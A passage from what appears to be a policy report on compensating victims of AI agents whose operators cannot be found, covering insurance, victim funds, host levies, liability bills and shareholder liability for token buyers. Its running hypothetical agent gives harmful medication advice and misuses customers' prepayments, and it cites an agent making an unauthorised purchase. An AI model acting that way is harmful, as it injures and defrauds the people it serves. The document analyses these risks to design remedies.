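Exclusions for AI soon followed. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, so a clinic could be uninsured if its chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for any use of AI in policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. General liability cover would have done little for the invented agent's travellers anyway, because they lost money and it pays mainly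 for injuries and damaged property.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Aioi Nissay Dowa's policy covers risks such as copyright infringement by generative AI. The Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that can pay out when a model performs worse than in its initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits companies' agents and has advertised cover of up to $50 million. That would easily cover the invented agent's losses, but a launcher who stays hidden can't undergo the assessment these products require.

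Insurers are most worried about many agents failing at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss in a year, and each pays a $10,000 annual premium, so the insurer collects $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays for about ten in a typical year, and for more than 20 less than once every 500 years. But if all the agents run on one model with a hidden fault, there may be no losses for 99 years and then 1,000 in a single year, which would cost $1 billion, or a century's premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

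Data on harms from AI agents are scarce. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) points out that car crashes and oil spills follow fairly well-known patterns, while agents can do harm in almost any setting. Haykel suggests a federal programme for reporting AI incidents and small compensation schemes in narrow fields, one of which might refund unauthorised purchases above a minimum amount. In an early case, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, though a purchase that small would probably fall below the minimum.

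### A fund for victims of drivers nobody can find

Compulsory insurance does not protect the victim when the wrongdoer ignores the law and disappears. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which dates from 1946, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute, according to the Department for Transport.

The victim of an untraced driver applies to the Bureau without suing anyone. Moore Barlow's *What happens if you are injured by an untraced driver?* explains that the Bureau investigates and pays if the unidentified person would probably have been liable. A victim who disagrees with the decision can go to arbitration. The victim doesn't have to find the driver or depend on the driver having money, but still has to show that somebody was at fault.

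The Bureau received 14,712 new hit-and-run claims in 2024, compared with 8,206 involving uninsured drivers. It settled the claims of more than 34,000 people across both groups that year and paid them over £400 million, or roughly £12,000 each. Settling a claim took 271 days by the end of the year. The levy on insurers was about £507 million, according to *Motor Insurance*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Greenwood, 2026). That is about £12 for each of the 42 million policies in the Bureau's database. Claims involving uninsured drivers accounted for around 2.2% of the average premium.

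Cover for property damage is much narrower. Ashfords' *The MIB's Untraced and Uninsured Driver Agreements* says the scheme pays for property damaged by an unidentified vehicle only if the claimant also suffered a "significant" injury. That means death, at least two nights in hospital or at least three sessions of outpatient treatment. Without a condition like this, drivers could hit a wall and blame a nonexistent car. The claimant also pays the first £400 of the damage, up from £300 before 2017, according to the Law Gazette. Even injury claims attract fraud. MIB defeated one claim, which had grown to about £4 million, after surveillance showed that the claimant's daily life didn't match the disabilities described.

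The Bureau also pays only when the victim can recover from nobody else. Park Square Barristers give the example of a passenger hurt in a crash that was 90% the fault of an unidentified driver and 10% the fault of the passenger's own driver. The passenger can recover everything from their own driver's insurer, so the Bureau pays nothing. Applied to AI, this rule could make a model developer that was 10% at fault pay for the entire loss.

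### Who would pay into a fund for AI agents

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has instead been financed mainly by a tax on oil, which was 9 cents a barrel in 2025. According to Haykel, it compensates victims promptly when the polluter can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. It can also pay for spills from an unknown source. Unlike the British scheme, it covers some purely financial losses, so a fisherman who loses a season's income can claim even if the oil never touched his boat.

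Oil is easy to tax by the barrel, but there is no equally good measure for agents. A levy on sales of AI models would miss open-weight models that can be downloaded for free, which people who hide that they launched an agent are especially likely to use. A levy on insurance premiums would raise little while few agents are insured. A levy on hosting companies is probably the best choice because most agents run on rented computers, but hosts can't easily tell which customers run agents, so they would have to spread the charge over nearly all of them.

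The levy could still be small. Suppose 100 agents a year each left $920,000 of losses unpaid, as the hypothetical agent does. The fund would need $92 million a year, plus its running costs. If participating hosts took $100 billion a year in fees, a levy of about 9 cents on every $100 would be enough.

Careful hosts could fairly object that they would be paying for careless ones. Part of the answer is that without a fund the loss falls on the victims, who had less influence over the agent than the hosts and earned nothing from it. But a flat levy has the same fault as a flat premium, because a host that checked its customers would pay as much as one that accepted anonymous cryptocurrency without checking anyone.

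The fund could fix much of this by charging hosts according to the claims their customers cause. Suppose one host has 20% of the industry's revenue but rents to the agents behind 60% of the claims. A flat levy on revenue would cost it $18.4 million a year, and a levy based on claims would cost $55.2 million. Under the claims-based levy, the host could save $36.8 million a year by bringing its claims record into line with other hosts'. The fund would need to find out which host each agent had used, so it should have the power to demand records from hosts and payment firms before they delete them.

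A collective levy also gives the industry a reason to pursue offenders. MIB notes that each uninsured driver taken off the road reduces what its members pay, and it funds police work against uninsured driving. Such a levy only works if everyone has to contribute. Haykel warns that the safest companies may leave a voluntary scheme to avoid subsidising the others, which would raise the cost for those that remain.

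Haykel also worries that companies will spend less on safety if a collective fund pays for their mistakes. A fund would make little difference to someone who launches a service and can't be found, since they would pay nothing anyway. But it could make known developers and hosts less careful, so it should keep the right to recover its costs from any of them that were legally liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows but does not require member states to create funds for some of these victims.

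### The invented agent with insurance or a fund

Suppose the law had required $1,000,000 of cover before a host could start the invented agent, and the insurer had charged the premiums in the earlier example. A careless launcher would have had to spend the whole $50,000 starting wallet on the premium and would probably have given up. A careful one would have paid $20,000 for the precaution and $10,000 for the policy, leaving $20,000 to run the business. If the insurer couldn't tell the two apart and had charged both $50,000, the careful launcher would have given up too.

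If the agent did start, the users' recovery would depend on which losses the policy or fund covered:

| Arrangement | Each traveller receives | The injured user receives | Total paid to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet alone | $160 | $32,000 | $80,000 |
| Liability insurance for injuries only | $267 | $400,000 | $480,000 |
| Fund on the British terms, which takes over the injured user's share of the wallet | $160 | $400,000 | $448,000 |
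| Fund that also covers financial losses above $400 and leaves the wallet to the travellers | $1,867 | $400,000 | $960,000 |

The British terms would suit the injured user if the overdose led to a hospital stay, or if the fund also covered less serious injuries, as the Bureau does. The fund would still have to decide whether the unknown launcher had been careless, perhaps without the agent's logs. A no-fault fund would avoid that question. Haykel cites the US programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring victims to prove fault.

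Covering the travellers is riskier for the fund because their losses are easy to fake. A dishonest launcher could open 300 wallets, send $2,000 from each to the agent, move the $600,000 back out and then claim compensation as 300 different travellers. At $1,600 per claim, the fund would pay out $480,000, and the launcher would have lost only the transaction fees. The fund could cover only card payments by customers with verified identities. That would exclude honest people who paid in cryptocurrency, which may be the only payment that an agent without a bank account accepts.

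## Proposals to make developers and funders pay when no operator can be found

A levy on hosts would spread victims' losses over many businesses that never dealt with the agent. Other proposals would charge particular people who helped create it, mainly developers and funders. Lawyers usually choose between possible defendants by considering who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, who had control, and who stood to profit. An ordinary travel company would fit all three descriptions. So would the invented agent's launcher, but if nobody can find the launcher, the descriptions fit different people. The model developer could have made the model more cautious about medicines, the host can switch off the computer, and the token buyers hoped to make money.

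### Strict liability for dangerous AI

American law applies strict liability to keeping a tiger and to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil proposes extending it to developers of frontier AI (the most capable models).

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and would use punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to cover uninsurable risks. Suppose a model causes a $1 million injury in an incident that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay only $20 billion. A court might add $8 million in punitive damages, which is one ten-thousandth of the $80 billion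 the developer could not have paid.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model state law that takes a similar approach. It argues mainly that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence about a model's design and training. The draft covers only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so it would not help the invented agent's users. Weil's rule would help them little more. A model that gives bad advice about medicines is not obviously comparable to dynamite, and strict liability for dangerous activities normally covers only physical harm, which the travellers did not suffer.

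Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to strict liability for general-purpose models, partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Suppose that each year a free model is worth $10 million to the public, earns its developer $200,000, and causes $1 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A strictly liable developer would lose $800,000 a year and withdraw the model, while a developer liable only for negligence could keep offering it. This is a good argument for applying negligence to free models, but it leaves the victims to bear the $1 million of harm. The argument is weaker for companies that charge for their models, because they can add the cost of accidents to the price.

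### Judging the agent's conduct by a human standard

Some legal claims, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such rules could give immunity to people who use AI programs, because the programs do not have intentions as humans do. Ayres and Balkin would rely on objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do. For the travellers, the issue would be whether a careful travel agency would have spent their prepayments on its own running costs, whatever the agent "meant" to do. Ayres and Balkin do not regard the programs as responsible actors, so the law still needs a rule for deciding which person pays.

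Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make AI developers liable regardless of how careful they were, and it defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, this applies when the AI's conduct would count as negligence or an intentional tort if a human had done the same. An earlier version, *H 5224* (2025), gave developers a defence if the AI had met the standard of care for people doing the same job. For example, they would not be liable for a dosing error that a careful pharmacist might also have made.

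The 2026 bill, which went to a committee that February, makes the developer liable only if neither the user of the AI nor an intermediary who modified it was at fault. If the launcher carelessly let the agent advise on medicines, the developer is not liable, and the victim can claim only against someone nobody can find. Legislators could fix this by amending the bill to disregard the fault of anyone the victim cannot identify after a reasonable search.

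### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product liability claim for harm from any kind of AI system. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, showed no further progress as of August 2026.

Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in foreseeable ways. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative.

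The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the travellers could sue too, which current product law mostly prevents. They might argue that the agent software should have kept customers' prepayments in a separate wallet. But the bill doesn't exempt free software, so a volunteer who wrote that software could owe the travellers the $552,000 that the wallet cannot cover, despite earning nothing and having no access to the agent. The best argument for making the volunteer pay is that adding a second wallet to the code might have taken little work.

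A developer would have a defence to strict liability if a "substantial modification" was the sole cause of the harm. The modification must be a deliberate change by a deployer (a person who uses or operates the system) that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. The defence would therefore rarely cover the retraining of an open-weight model or an agent's changes to its own code.

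If the launcher was also at fault, the bill makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss. If a court limited each party to its own portion and blamed the launcher for 40% of the overdose, the developer would owe $240,000 of the $400,000.

Some legislation would instead protect developers. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill would restrict lawsuits over events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. It would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Haykel calls immunity in return for such measures the "carrot". This immunity may encourage openness, but when no operator can be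 found, it could also remove the only defendant able to pay.

### Developers who cannot recall their models

Companies that release open models have a reasonable objection to these proposals. Gilrein (2026), writing for the trade group TechNet, argued that Rhode Island's bill would make them liable for a vast range of uses they do not control. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) added that a model's original developer can see little of how others use it. Developers also cannot recall model files that strangers have copied to their own computers.

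The developer did control the model before release, however, and could have tested it on medical questions. If $1 million of extra testing made the model safer for 10,000 services, the testing would cost $100 per service, probably much less than if each launcher did its own. The developer could do little to protect the travellers, who lost their money because of how a stranger's business handled it. This supports making developers pay for dangerous faults in the models they release, but not for everything an agent built on those models does.

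Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to treating AI agents like human agents. They would improve the software and make it easier for users to prevent or correct its mistakes. They rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. For example, an airline's API can accept valid bookings and reject everything else an agent tries. They would also train agents to be loyal to their users and to explain their actions, so that users could step in before or after something went wrong.

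Leaving responsibility with the user makes sense when the user has asked an agent to book a holiday and can check the result. But nobody supervises the hypothetical agent, and its customers cannot correct its instructions. A payment API that worked like escrow might have protected the travellers, but it would not have stopped the dosing advice, which reached the injured user as ordinary text. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will work well even when someone is watching, because agents act at great speed and scale and people cannot interpret their decisions.

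### Liability as a last resort

A legislature could make the operator liable first and hold someone else liable only if a proper search for the operator failed. The AI LEAD Act has a similar rule for missing developers. If a court cannot reach the developer, or the developer is insolvent, the deployer can be liable in its place and then try to recover the money from the developer. Victims of an untraceable agent would need a rule that makes the developer liable when the operator cannot be found.

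*Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes law professor Andrew Verstein's proposal for another last resort, in which the state where a company was incorporated would pay victims when the company cannot. States might respond by making shareholders pay part of the cost. The proposal could discourage states from letting AI-run companies incorporate without adequate funds, but an agent that never registered as a company has no state of incorporation.

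If the model developer had to pay whenever no operator could be found, it would owe the hypothetical agent's users $920,000 because a stranger had hidden successfully, which the developer could do little to prevent. The users would also have less reason to look for whoever launched the agent, since a rich company would have to pay them.

The host is a better choice on all three grounds because it can identify its customers, controls the computer, and collects the rent. If identity checks cost $5 each, a host with 100,000 customers would spend $500,000 on them, which is less than it would owe for one agent like this. The same goes for a company like Conway Research. Whoever pays should take over the victims' claims against the operator, in case the operator is found later.

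### Making funders pay in proportion

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argued in 1991 that limited liability creates the judgment-proof problem even when a company's shareholders are rich. They proposed that shareholders cover whatever tort damages the company cannot pay, in proportion to their holdings:

$$P_i = s_i \times (L - A)$$

where L is the loss, A is the company's assets, s is shareholder i's fraction of the shares and P is what that shareholder pays.

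In one example, a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10 million under the proportionate rule, but could owe the full $200 million under the rule that applies to partners. Under the proportionate rule, investors do not need to know how rich their fellow shareholders are, and can safely spread their money over many companies. However, victims do not recover the amounts owed by shareholders who cannot pay.

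For the invented agent, the rule would divide the loss according to each party's share of the original $50,000. After the wallet pays $80,000, $920,000 remains. Each buyer owes 16% of that, or $147,200. The unknown launcher's 20%, or $184,000, goes uncollected. If all five buyers pay, the users recover $816,000, or nearly 82 cents on the dollar. Each traveller receives $1,632 and the injured user receives $326,400.

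Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophe was unlikely to exceed a public company's value by more than about five times. An investor with $5,000 in such a company might then owe $25,000, which is painful but bearable for someone with a $100,000 portfolio. Each of the agent's buyers, by contrast, would owe 18.4 times their stake, because the agent had so little money compared with the harm it could do.

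Tokens change hands easily, so the law must also fix a date for deciding who owes what. If that were the date of judgment, holders could escape liability by selling as soon as they heard about a lawsuit. Hansmann and Kraakman would use the date when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor, whichever comes first. An agent may have no human managers, so a court might have to use the date of the first serious complaint in its message log. The blockchain would show which wallets held tokens on that date.

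### Collecting from funders who hide or have little money

Suing five people for $147,200 each is worthwhile, but if 5,000 people had each bought $8 of tokens, they would owe $147.20 each, and identifying one of them could easily cost more than that. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, suggested hearing all the claims in one court and charging shareholders the cost of collecting from them. That could work for shares registered to named people or brokers, but much less well for tokens in anonymous wallets.

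In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) proposes making a company's controllers liable instead of all its shareholders, which would avoid the mass of lawsuits. Anyone who actually controlled the company would be liable, even without owning shares, but someone who had the power to control it and never used it would not. Controllers anywhere would have to accept the authority of American courts before doing business in the United States. The launcher probably controlled the invented agent, so this rule might add nothing to the $80,000. As with partnership liability, investors would also have a reason to leave every decision to the agent.

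The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected that shares in risky companies would move to investors, particularly abroad, whom courts could not make pay. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that the law could require about 60% of the shareholders in a hazardous industry to be within reach of American courts, unless the company bought a lot of insurance. Such a quota would be hard to enforce on anonymously traded tokens.

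Hansmann and Kraakman also worried about "high rollers", owners with few other assets who are willing to risk bankruptcy. They quote a 1990 report about a Texas oil trader who offered to own refiners' oil while it was in transit, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American property and move his family to Switzerland, out of the courts' reach. They expected such people to be rare, because the owner of a chemical plant needs capital and expertise. By contrast, the invented agent needed only $50,000, and its launcher may have known nothing about travel or medicine.

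### Lenders who stay out of management

Hansmann and Kraakman would exempt genuine lenders from liability. Lenders would collect from the company's assets before accident victims do, and the victims would recover any unpaid damages from the shareholders.

The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the clean-up, but exempts a lender that holds a site as security and takes no part in managing it. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), an appeals court reasoned that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower handled waste. Congress narrowed this liability in 1996, so that a lender does not lose the exemption by having influence it never uses, or by inspecting the site and insisting on a clean-up. A similar rule for AI agents could let lenders keep an off switch and use it in an emergency without becoming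 liable.

Funders might call their investments loans to avoid liability. Suppose the five buyers had lent the agent their $40,000, leaving the launcher as its only owner. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's order of payment, the lenders would take their $40,000 from the wallet first, and the users would share the other $40,000, or four cents on the dollar. The launcher alone would owe the remaining $960,000.

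Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts treat loans as shares when people had clearly used them to evade liability. A loan whose interest rose with the agent's profits would be an obvious candidate, but a fixed-rate loan would be harder to reclassify. Legislators could instead exempt lenders from liability only if they had checked that the agent had an identifiable owner or adequate insurance.

### What counts as funding an agent

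A law that made everyone who gave the agent money liable would include its victims. The 300 travellers supplied $600,000, twelve times as much as the launcher and token buyers together. They paid for a service, had no control and expected no profit, so none of the three grounds justifies charging them. The case for charging other funders depends on what they could do and what they expected in return:

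| Contribution | Influence over safety | Expected gain | Suitable liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher's starting money | Chooses the model, task and limits | Usually profits | The whole loss, as operator |
| Tokens bought from the project | Can demand safeguards before paying | Profits or a higher resale price | A proportionate share |
| Tokens bought from another holder | Can vote, if the tokens allow it, or refuse to buy | Profits or a higher resale price | A proportionate share, if held on the liability date |
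| Computing credit | Can demand checks and may be able to stop the agent | Repayment, fees or part of the revenue | None for an ordinary loan, a proportionate share if it takes part of the profits |
| Ordinary payment for a service | Almost none | The service | None |

Buying a token from another holder gives the agent no new money, but exempting those buyers would let the original buyers escape liability by selling to a friend. Under a proportionate liability rule, even a small starting credit for computing could make a platform liable for nearly the whole loss if the agent has no other funds, as may be true of a new iLands agent, and the platform takes a cut of its earnings.

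### Who would still buy the tokens

Suppose a careless agent has a 5% chance each year of causing the $1,000,000 loss, and its wallet would again cover $80,000. Each buyer then faces an expected bill of $7,360 a year on an $8,000 investment. The $20,000 precaution in the insurance example reduces the chance to 1% and the expected bill to $1,472. Each buyer would pay $3,200 for a 16% share of the precaution and save $5,888, so the buyers have good reason to insist on it. Five people could probably agree to do so, but thousands might not, and Carney (1998) notes in *Limited Liability* that scattered shareholders may be poor monitors of risk.

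The liability would weigh less on people who can avoid paying. If victims had a 10% chance of finding a buyer, that buyer's expected bill for the careless agent would be $736. That buyer could therefore offer up to $6,624 more for the tokens than someone easy to find. The tokens would tend to pass to people who were hidden, abroad or short of money, much as Grundfest predicted for shares. A legislature could discourage this by keeping sellers liable unless they could name a buyer able to pay.

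Cautious investors might still buy tokens in an insured agent. With the precaution and the $10,000 policy from the earlier example, each buyer's share of the safety costs would be $4,800 a year, and the insurer would cover the loss. The agent would have to earn at least $30,000 a year above its other running costs before anyone made a profit. Many agents could not earn that much, and some of those would never start. Hansmann and Kraakman might not regret this, because a venture that can attract neither an insurer nor investors willing to go uninsured may well do society more harm than good.
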